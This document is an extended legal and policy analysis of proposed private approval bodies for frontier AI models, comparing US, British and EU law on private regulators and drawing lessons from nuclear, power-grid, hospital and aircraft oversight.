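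The White House statement of 3 December, which set the deadlines for auditors and board reviews, also covered the first two layers. By 31 December each company would form its internal team and announce how it would monitor its models, including for unexpected access to computer systems. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may have little to check at first. The board reviews are the least firm commitment, because CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold them on time.

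Voluntary promises to a White House can weaken when the president changes. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety promises they had made to the Biden administration, and only some said yes. The others may not have stopped keeping them, but the response suggests that companies may treat such promises partly as a relationship with the current president.

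### How the FTC could enforce a promise

The FTC could give some of these promises legal force. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's usual test, a company breaks the law if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

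The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Facebook accepted an FTC order over such promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI case might involve a developer that advertises an independent audit of its safety controls when the auditor has seen only a slide presentation. If banks chose the model partly because of the audit, the claim would be misleading and important.

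The companies have already used the accord to reassure the public. Zuckerberg wrote in a post, reproduced by The Western Journal, that the accord should make people more confident in every lab's technology. A general hope like this is hard to enforce, but if a company later said it had carried out all four layers, that would be a factual claim the FTC could check.

The December dates would be harder to enforce. They come from a White House statement, so the FTC would first have to show that a company had made the promises to its customers or publicly adopted them. Also, a company that "will aim" to hold a meeting hasn't promised to hold it.

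Even in a strong case, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the practice and seek fines if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the method the commission had often used to recover customers' money. The FTC's power over deception doesn't let it decide whether a model is safe, because a developer that honestly promises very little has deceived nobody. A company can also openly leave the accord.

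Politics limits the FTC too. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, so the White House that negotiated the accord has considerable influence over whether the FTC enforces it. Officials could also use the threat of an FTC case to press a company for something it never promised.

### When does a request become a threat?

The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission couldn't ban books or fine sellers, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done in response.

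One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The state argued that the commission had only given advice. The Court disagreed, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The distributor's cooperation was not voluntary, even though no law required it.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. According to the NRA, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to continue. It said Vullo could criticize the NRA and urge companies to avoid it, but couldn't use her power over insurers to punish its speech. In 2025, an appeals court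 held that she was nevertheless immune from damages, so even a valid claim may not bring compensation.

To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts look at an official's wording and tone, her power over the recipient, any mention of consequences and whether the recipient understood the message as a threat. None of these is decisive by itself. An official who sends a developer evidence of a dangerous flaw and argues for a delay is persuading it. If she adds that its export licences may depend on the answer, she is probably coercing it.

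OpenAI's case is in between. No published message contains a threat, and OpenAI gave a commercial reason for agreeing. However, the government made its request known two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's models offline, when any developer could see what might happen if it refused. Kessler's comment about "tools" came later, so it can't show what OpenAI had heard in June, but it would matter a great deal to the next company asked. The April request to Anthropic is also ambiguous. The Pentagon had already punished the company, which makes a threat easier to infer, but that dispute was about military uses rather than access to Mythos.

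### Do these cases cover AI models?

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, but the government would reply that it restricted a hacking tool rather than speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. That holding helps a developer that publishes its weights or code more than one whose customers send prompts to its servers. Legion LegalTech has argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress protects from some sanctions.

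Anthropic would have a simpler argument if it could show that officials restricted its models because of its public position on surveillance and weapons. That would be retaliation for ordinary political speech, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a model is speech. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth helped this argument when he celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But he did not issue the order, and Commerce can cite the jailbreak as a separate reason.

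If the speech cases don't apply, a developer could still argue that officials coerced a private body into refusing its model, which would make the refusal state action. The developer could then demand due process. It could also challenge the officials for using powers that Congress never gave them.

### Who may sue, and with what evidence?

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes indirect government pressure hard to challenge in court. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing to sue. Each plaintiff had to link the removal of particular posts to pressure from a particular official, but the platforms had their own moderation policies and had removed similar posts before the officials contacted them. To get an order against future pressure, the plaintiffs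 also had to show that it was likely to harm them again.

A developer that the government restrains directly can easily meet this test. So can a customer if the developer admits why it cut off access, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI's statement that it acted at the government's request would help a customer excluded from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the customer would still have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have given it access.

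A refusal by SAFA would be harder to trace to the government, because SAFA would have safety reasons of its own. Suppose its testers decide on Monday that a model has passed. On Tuesday a Commerce official phones the director and mentions the export licences that SAFA's founding companies will need. On Wednesday SAFA refuses the model without any new test result. This would be strong evidence that the decision was the government's. If the testers had instead fixed the pass mark months earlier and the model had clearly missed it, the refusal would look like SAFA's own decision.

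Most cases would fall between these two, so the developer would need records of who spoke to whom and when. Earlier drafts of the decision would show whether the testers had changed their minds, and a rival model's test results would show whether they had applied the same standard to both models. The official's power over SAFA's members could matter more than his power over SAFA, since the members fund SAFA and could suffer if it ignored him.

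SAFA could make such disputes easier to resolve by accepting official requests only in writing and giving the affected developer a copy. Classified evidence would need an exception, but SAFA could still record that an official had supplied it. Without such a rule, a developer might suspect official pressure behind every unexpected refusal and have no practical way to prove it.

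## Where do British and European courts draw the line?

British judges can review a private body's decision if the body does a public job that the government relies on it to do. A developer might therefore not have to prove that an official pressed the approval body to refuse its model. European Union (EU) law also places some public duties on private certifiers and standards writers, with a different test for each duty.

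### The Takeover Panel

In 1986, Norton Opax and Datafin were competing to buy a British printing firm. Datafin complained to the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers that an investor who bought shares above the bid price had been working with Norton Opax. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin went to court.

Associations of bankers, insurers and other businesses chose most of the dozen or so members of the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, and the Bank of England appointed its chairman. According to the Court of Appeal in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1986), the Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the people it regulated. But it wrote the takeover code, decided who had broken it and could in practice shut offenders out of the market.

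The judges held that they could review the Panel's decisions, mainly because of how the government used the Panel. The Department of Trade and Industry had left detailed takeover rules out of its regulations because it preferred to rely on the Panel's code. The Stock Exchange treated a breach of the code as misconduct, and it could use a statutory power to keep an offender's shares off its official list.

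Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, thought "self-regulation" could mean either that people hold themselves to a code or that a group uses its "collective power to force themselves and others" to obey one. He put the Panel in the second category. Sacks makes a similar point about the "S" in a self-regulatory organization. Donaldson concluded only that somebody had to be able to check the Panel, not that it was a government agency. Parliament gave the Panel statutory powers in 2006, two decades after the courts began to treat its work as public.

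### The Jockey Club

The Aga Khan's filly Aliysa won the Oaks, a major English horse race, in 1989, but the Jockey Club disqualified her after finding traces of a banned substance in her urine. Nobody could take a serious part in British racing without accepting the club's rules, so its power over racing was at least as great as the Panel's over takeovers.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless refused in 1992 to review the decision. *Rosamund Smith Semi-Final Respondent E-Bundle* (Sanders and Tidmarsh, 2025) reproduces the judgment, in which Sir Thomas Bingham called the club's powers in many ways public but "in no sense governmental". The powers came from contracts with owners, trainers and racecourses, and the government had never made the club part of a regulatory system. The Aga Khan had little choice about signing his contract, but he had signed it and could sue under it if the hearing had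 been unfair.

The judges disagreed about whether the government would have had to regulate racing if the Jockey Club hadn't. Bingham thought it probably would, and his two colleagues doubted it. Since Bingham still ruled for the club, a body's importance to the public can't be enough to make it subject to judicial review. Lord Justice Hoffmann described the Takeover Panel's work as "a privatisation of the business of government itself" and saw nothing comparable in racing.

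### How a British court would treat SAFA

Under the two cases, a court asks whether the body's power comes only from the consent of the people it regulates and, if not, whether the government has made the body part of its own system of regulation. Later judges have asked more loosely whether a decision has a "sufficient public element", a test that Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* admits is very broad and perhaps question-begging.

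If SAFA operated in Britain as its founders describe it, its refusal of a Google model would resemble Aliysa's disqualification. Google would have agreed to the rules and could sue SAFA for breaking them. But the government could turn SAFA into something like the Panel without passing a law or changing SAFA. Ministers might announce that they wouldn't regulate frontier models because SAFA already did, while existing regulators penalised banks and hospitals for using models that SAFA had refused. A British court could then review SAFA's refusals, whereas an American court would probably still call them private.

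The outcome is less certain for a developer that had never joined. Bingham left open the position of people with no contract. Hoffmann noted that the club could ban outsiders only because racecourses had agreed to keep them out, and he still regarded the club's power as private. Cloud providers that agreed to turn away unapproved models would play much the same role as the racecourses.

The outsider's best argument comes from an earlier case about the Jockey Club's power to allocate race dates to racecourses. One judge thought this power was very like a statutory licensing power and would have reviewed it if precedent had allowed. Approving a model before release is closer to allocating race dates than to punishing a member for breaking a rule. Still, in *Mullins, Regina (on the Application of) v The Jockey Club* (2005), the court again refused judicial review, even though the claimant argued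 that he had no contract with the club's appeal board.

An outsider might instead bring a claim under competition law or the common-law rule against unreasonable restraints of trade. Judges are cautious about these claims too. In *Bradley v The Jockey Club* (2005), the Court of Appeal upheld a jockey's five-year ban, partly because trade regulators are usually better than courts at judging how serious a breach is.

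A developer that wins the right to judicial review may still not get its model released. Datafin persuaded the court that the Panel's decisions could be reviewed, but it still lost its case. The court would consider only whether the Panel had misunderstood the law, acted irrationally or followed an unfair procedure, and would not weigh the evidence again. It did act quickly, giving its reasons ten days after the first judge had rejected Datafin's application.

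Donaldson also expected courts to let the Panel's decisions stand during a bid and correct any mistakes afterwards, because thousands of shareholders would be relying on those decisions when they traded. That reason is weaker for an AI model awaiting approval, since nobody has yet made a purchase that a court order would disrupt. A judge might therefore intervene sooner, but would probably order a fair retest rather than the release of a model that testers thought dangerous.

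### When a private certificate controls a market

The EU's rules on the free movement of goods normally restrict governments, but in 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied them to a private certifier, the German gas and water association DVGW. The DVGW had cancelled the certificate for copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company, because Fra.bo had not submitted a successful result from a new 3,000-hour test.

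European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) explains that Germany did not finance the DVGW and had no decisive influence over its certificates. The court still held that the association had to respect free movement, for three reasons:

- German law presumed that fittings with a DVGW certificate met national requirements.
- A manufacturer had no real alternative to the DVGW.
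- Few German customers would buy a fitting without the certificate.

Locatelli (2007), a member of the European Parliament, had already complained about this monopoly in *Obstacles posed by a German certification body to free competition*. After the ruling, the DVGW had to justify its test much as a government must, by showing that it served a good purpose such as public health and was no stricter than necessary. European Law Blog criticises the court for saying little about how a private body should do this.

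Market power alone might not be enough. The wording quoted by van Leeuwen (2013) covers a certifier whose approval counts as compliance under national law and whose refusal restricts sales. If customers merely preferred SAFA-approved models, SAFA would fit only part of that description. If a European government also presumed those models lawful, SAFA would look much more like the DVGW.

Competition law can apply to a body whether or not a government recognises it. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, ran profitable competitions of their own and required anyone starting a new competition between clubs to get their approval. In the 2023 *European Superleague* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that they could not keep this power without clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria and a proper procedure. If SAFA came to dominate access to the European market, its founders would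 face the same objection, because they would be approving products that compete with their own.

Licensed verifiers would be in a better position, because a private company in the EU can issue a compulsory certificate and remain an ordinary business. Italy requires contractors that want larger public building jobs to get a certificate from one of several private companies. Lexgo's *Court of Justice held that national legislation imposing an obligation to participate* reports that these companies held no special or exclusive rights, because they all had the same powers and new ones could enter the market. Italy later argued that it could require them to have their registered offices in Italy because their work was connected with official authority. Agence Europe's *Member states cannot require certification bodies to have their registered office* (2015) reports that the Court of Justice ruled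 against Italy.

### Private standards as part of EU law

James Elliott, an Irish builder, bought crushed rock for a building that was later damaged. The rock was supposed to meet a European standard that CEN, a private standards organisation, had written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard "forms part of EU law".

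The ruling depended on the standard's legal effect and the Commission's control over it. Products that met the standard were presumed fit for use and could be sold throughout the EU. The Commission had ordered the standard, approved the work plan, checked the final draft and published a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal. The standard had legal effect even though manufacturers could prove fitness in other ways. But the court limited that effect to market access, so Irish judges were free to decide by other evidence whether the rock satisfied the builder's contract.

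*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads the case as a ruling only about the court's power to interpret such standards. The 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* case makes that reading hard to defend. Two nonprofits had asked the Commission for four toy safety standards, and the Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The court ordered disclosure, reasoning that people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

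Schepel (2013) argues in *The New Approach to the New Approach* that the Fra.bo ruling and a 2012 regulation on standards overhauled the system without anyone having planned it. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) report in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that the European Parliament called for more control over the standards bodies after the James Elliott ruling.

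Even if every large developer used SAFA's benchmarks, they would become EU law only if the Commission obtained a standard that included them from a recognised European standards organisation and published a reference to it. Hassabis's plan to keep the test questions secret would then become awkward.

### Bodies that count as the state

A directive is an EU law that national governments must write into their own law. If a government fails to do so, people can sometimes rely on the directive in court, but only against the state. The Court of Justice has therefore had to decide which bodies count as part of the state.

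In *Foster v British Gas* (1990), women challenged a rule that had made them retire earlier than men when British Gas was still state-owned. The court said that a directive could bind a body that provided a public service under state control and had special powers to do so.

*Farrell v Whitty* (2017) extended this to a private association, a bureau run by Irish insurers that compensated people injured by uninsured drivers. The court held that state control was unnecessary if a body had a task in the public interest and special powers to carry it out. The bureau had both, because Irish law required every motor insurer to join it and help fund it.

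A European version of Thomas's SRO would probably meet that test, since it would protect the public and membership would be mandatory for developers. The same body would fail the *Lebron* test in the United States. Meeting the European test has narrower consequences, however. People could enforce directives against the SRO, such as those on sex discrimination, but it wouldn't count as a government department for every purpose.

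### How much the Commission may delegate

EU law has its own limit on delegating public power to private bodies. In the 1950s, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private organisations run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, refused to pay what they said it owed. In 1958 the Community's court ruled for Meroni, holding that an authority could delegate clearly defined tasks that it could check against objective criteria, but not a broad discretion to make policy. It also couldn't use delegation to avoid its own duties, such as giving reasons for decisions.

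The court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it let the EU's securities agency ban some short selling in emergencies. But the agency is a public body, and the legislation set out when it could act. The Commission could probably hire a private laboratory to measure how much a model helps with making a pathogen. It would have a much weaker legal case for letting the laboratory decide how much help was too much and ban models on that basis.

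This resembles the American private nondelegation doctrine, but the *Meroni* ruling also limits how much judgment the private body may exercise.

### Who assesses AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides the work according to the type of AI.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before release | Who can order it off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants | The developer | National authorities |
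| Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices that need outside assessment | A notified body; for some biometric systems, the developer if it follows official standards | National authorities |
| The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the code of practice | The Commission |

Notified bodies put the licensed-verifier model into practice. They are usually private testing companies that a national authority has approved to certify systems. Where the Act requires a certificate, the developer can't lawfully sell the system without one, though the developer can appeal against a refusal. The Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer and its competitors, which would rule out a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled.

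According to National Law Review, amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, no developer needs a notified body's certificate under the Act.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold that Thomas and Google propose. The developer must tell the Commission about the model, test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, impose fines and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

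A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission a safety report on each new model and generally have to let independent evaluators examine the model. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it has met them. The code is therefore not a licence, and following it doesn't prevent the Commission from investigating.

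### What an American certificate would be worth

Under the AI Act, a certificate from SAFA or a federally supervised SRO would be evidence. A developer could include the test results in its report to the Commission, which could decide how much weight to give them. The American body might also qualify as an outside evaluator under the code if it was competent and independent enough.

The certificate would not create a legal presumption that the model complied with the Act, and it could not replace a notified body's certificate. American testers could become notified bodies only under an agreement between the EU and the United States. The existing 1998 agreement covers products such as telecommunications equipment but not AI. Google hopes that other countries would automatically accept models its FARO had verified, but in the EU this would therefore require a treaty or a change in European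 law. Britain would not have to recognise the certificate either.

A refusal in the US would have no automatic effect in Europe, so the developer could still launch the model there. But the Commission could ask for the failed tests and use them to justify restricting the model. Few developers would want to defend launching a model in Europe after it had been judged too dangerous for Americans.

### The same body under three legal systems

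| Question | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a purely private body's refusal a public decision? | No, unless officials compel it or join in | No, if its power comes only from consent | No, but competition law applies |
| What if the government comes to rely on the body without a statute? | Reliance alone is not enough | Courts can probably review its decisions | Free-movement law may apply if the certificate has legal effect and controls sales |
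| Is an SRO with compulsory membership and an industry-chosen board part of the state? | Probably not | Courts can review how it uses its statutory powers | Probably, when someone relies on a directive |
| Can the legislature give a private body the final say? | No, an agency must keep it | Yes, if Parliament does so clearly | Not over broad policy choices that belong to EU institutions |

Courts differ partly because treating a body as governmental has different consequences in each place. In the United States, it subjects the body to constitutional rules on speech, appointments and due process all at once, so judges are reluctant to do it. A British judge can review one decision without settling whether the body is governmental for other purposes, and can still refuse to overturn that decision. The Court of Justice mostly asks whether a private body can block trade or stop people from using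 their rights under EU law, and it can learn little about either from the body's founding documents.

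## What have private approval bodies in other industries done in practice?

A body's legal status is a poor guide to how its staff will act when a powerful company wants something dangerous approved. Better evidence comes from four American examples, which range from a nuclear institute with no legal powers to aircraft makers whose own employees sign approvals for the government.

### Nuclear plants: pressure from peers and insurers

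American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect every plant. The federal audit report *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) put the interval between inspections at about 17 months at the time. If the teams find a serious gap, they document it as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant to close it, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

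INPO can't order a plant to do anything. Its board consists entirely of utility executives, and each plant's chief executive hears the inspectors' criticism in person. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a plant's INPO rating also affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay start-up until they fixed safety problems. SAFA would need similar influence to stop a release.

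INPO's ratings have no legal force, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has nothing to overrule. When GAO studied the system, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that they broadly matched the NRC's own findings, but could not base regulatory action on them. The NRC ran its own inspections, and GAO found no evidence that it was replacing them with INPO's evaluations. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from 10 a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, it also chose not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public heard less about these problems.

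The worst known failure came in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's thick steel lid. INPO's regular inspections hadn't prevented the damage. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes an NRC task force's conclusion that the near miss was preventable and that the owner, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up on known problems. INPO blamed the plant in its own report for putting production ahead of safety. The public learned this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

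The state has not gained more control since then. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC plans to reduce its own plant inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. But only one of the nine startups in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The government may therefore rely more on private inspectors while some of the newest companies remain outside their oversight.

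### The power grid: a regulator that can't write the rules

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The grid's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write and enforce them.

Industry experts draft NERC's standards, and the affected companies vote on them. Mondaq's *FERC confirms that NERC must comply with its directives regarding reliability standards* explains that FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or demand a new one on a particular subject, but it can't draft the text.

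FERC used these powers heavily at first. *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, but ordered changes to 56 of the 83. FERC therefore accepted only about a quarter of the 107 without asking for changes or more information. NERC had largely adapted this first batch from the old voluntary rules, so these figures probably overstate how often FERC intervenes now.

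FERC scrutinizes penalties less closely. They take effect about a month after NERC files them unless FERC decides to review them, and FERC usually lets them stand. In one case it did review, it upheld a $52,000 fine against a power company (FERC's *Orders Archives 2015* (2015)).

The arrangement nearly broke down in 2010. The Energy Law Journal article *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* describes how FERC found that NERC was ignoring some of its demands or responding too slowly. One cause was NERC's voting system, which required a two-thirds majority of industry voters before a draft could reach NERC's board. FERC worried that companies could block a standard it had lawfully demanded. In its *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010), FERC told NERC to change the system. Later that year, FERC accepted that it could not "dictate the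 specific content" of a standard and that NERC could address FERC's concerns in another way, according to Morgan Lewis (2010).

NERC then gave its board a way to proceed despite a failed vote. The board didn't use it until August 2024, for a standard meant to keep solar, wind and battery plants connected during grid disturbances. FERC approved that standard in July 2025.

Delay has also harmed people. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for cold weather. NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze left more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and more than 200 people died. The first compulsory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. FERC shares the blame because it could have demanded them after 2011.

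In this case, control did move toward the state, with a large shift after the 2003 blackout and a smaller one after 2010. Mark Thomas's proposed AI body would avoid a deadlock like the one in 2010 because the agency supervising it could impose its own rule.

### Hospitals: a second inspection

A hospital must meet federal safety conditions before Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans, will pay for its patients' care. State inspectors can check the hospital, or it can pay a private accreditor whose approval counts as proof that it meets the conditions. About 82 percent of participating hospitals use an accreditor. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supervises the accreditors. The largest, the Joint Commission, covered 2,922 of the 3,509 accredited hospitals in fiscal 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

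The Joint Commission decides which hospitals pass. CMS has checked a sample of these decisions by sending state inspectors to the same hospitals within 60 days, without telling them what the Joint Commission had found. The "disparity rate" is the share of these hospitals where the Joint Commission missed at least one serious deficiency that the state inspectors found.

| Joint Commission hospitals | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020, until 4 March |
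|---|---|---|
| Inspected again by the state | 88 | 26 |
| Serious deficiency found by the state | 43 | 11 |
| Serious deficiency missed by the Joint Commission | 37 | 10 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 38% |

The disparity rate understates how often the Joint Commission misses serious deficiencies where they exist, because it includes hospitals that had none. Among hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency, the Joint Commission had missed at least one at 86 percent of them in 2019 and 91 percent in 2020. The pandemic stopped the second inspections in March 2020, so there are no figures for 2021.

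CMS warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work. One missed deficiency counts against it even if the two teams agreed on everything else, and some problems may have appeared between the visits. Many of the misses involved buildings and fire safety rather than patient care. The samples were also small. Still, an earlier audit, GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), found a similar pattern. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those 157. The Joint Commission had also found some problems that the state inspectors missed.

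When state inspectors find a serious deficiency, CMS withdraws the hospital's "deemed" status and puts the hospital under state oversight until it fixes the problem. By that measure, the government overrode the Joint Commission at nearly half of the hospitals it checked in 2019, but it checked only about 8 percent of the Joint Commission's hospital inspections that year.

These misses may not make much difference to patients. Lam and colleagues (2018), in the medical journal BMJ, compared outcomes for about 4.2 million Medicare patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at hospitals that state inspectors had checked. The difference was not statistically significant by the study's standard. Private accreditation therefore seems to do about as well as state inspection, though this doesn't show that either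 does well.

Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they inspect. MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reports that they often gave this advice just before an inspection, and that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over safety.

Control has gradually moved toward the government. Congress wrote the Joint Commission's special status into the Medicare law in 1965, so CMS couldn't withdraw it. In 2008 Congress passed a law ending that status, and the Joint Commission now needs CMS's approval like any other accreditor. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) calls regulating hospitals through accreditation an "inherently governmental function", which is close to Sacks's view of a FINRA for AI.

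That rule takes effect in June 2027 and restricts paid advice. Accreditors that score badly will have to publish an improvement plan, according to the Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*. But the rule also phases out the second inspections. State inspectors will instead accompany the accreditors and watch them work, as the American Hospital Association explains. This reduces the burden on hospitals, but people tend to be more careful when watched, and CMS will lose its best measure of what accreditors miss. An AI supervisor should keep the kind of check CMS is giving up and retest a sample of approved models without knowing the private body's results.

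### Aircraft: when company staff act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing pays these employees, who approve Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its staff had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The arrangement is the reverse of a supervised SRO, because the government holds the power to approve and delegates it to the company. It would be like CAISI letting OpenAI's engineers approve OpenAI's models.

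Nobody has published a rate at which the FAA overrules these employees, but inquiries into the 737 MAX found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee described two disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which the managers sided with Boeing.

Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the design process. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees with delegated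 authority said they had felt undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses for this work.
- Managers who interfere with these employees can face penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.
- The FAA can't delegate approval of certain new critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

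The reform didn't end delegation. In February 2024, expert reviewers that Congress had asked for reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it gave part of that work back, and the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

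The 737 MAX case is the most worrying one for AI, because the developer knows the most about a new model and can still be surprised by it. If a supervising agency has only a few testers, it needs to choose for itself which results to check.

### Would models wait in line?

Sacks compares approval of AI models with drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2026 he argued that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its lead over China. He put that lead at six to nine months, so he said "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The FDA takes much longer than 30 days to approve a new drug, but it also makes a quicker decision that more closely resembles Hassabis's proposal.

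| Decision | Official time limit | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a frontier model, under Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days at first | Not stated |
| Start of human trials of a new drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of a new drug | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, usually after a 60-day initial check | The drug stays off the market |
| Certification of a new large aircraft | No fixed limit | The manufacturer waits |
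| A NERC penalty | About 30 days for FERC to step in | The penalty takes effect |

Measured approval times vary just as widely. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, although it was still designing and testing the aircraft for most of that time. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in the medical journal JAMA, found that the FDA's review time for new drugs fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. The time from the first permitted human trial to approval stayed at about eight years, mostly because companies needed that long to gather evidence.

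An AI body's speed would therefore depend on what it asked developers to prove. Tests of whether a model can write exploits or help someone make a pathogen could be completed within a month. If the body wanted proof that a model would remain safe with millions of users, it might need a long trial release, which would make the comparison with drugs much more accurate.

An approval body also needs enough staff to keep up with submissions. Suppose ten developers each submitted four models a year and every test took 30 days. The body would need to test just over three models at once, on average. Three teams of testers would fall further behind every month, while five would usually keep up unless several developers launched together.

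Sacks said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The FDA became faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which weakens the argument that only a private body can be quick. Private bodies can also develop backlogs. At the end of fiscal 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted their work, hospital and home-care accreditors had backlogs that included 314 home health agencies and 247 hospices (CMS).

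Licensing verifiers would add a delay at the start. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has 210 days to decide whether to approve an accreditor, so a similar system for AI might take most of a year to approve its first verifiers. After that, several verifiers could work at once.

A strict deadline can also lead to rushed approvals. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. AI testers who must finish by day 30 might likewise pass a model they would have examined further with more time.

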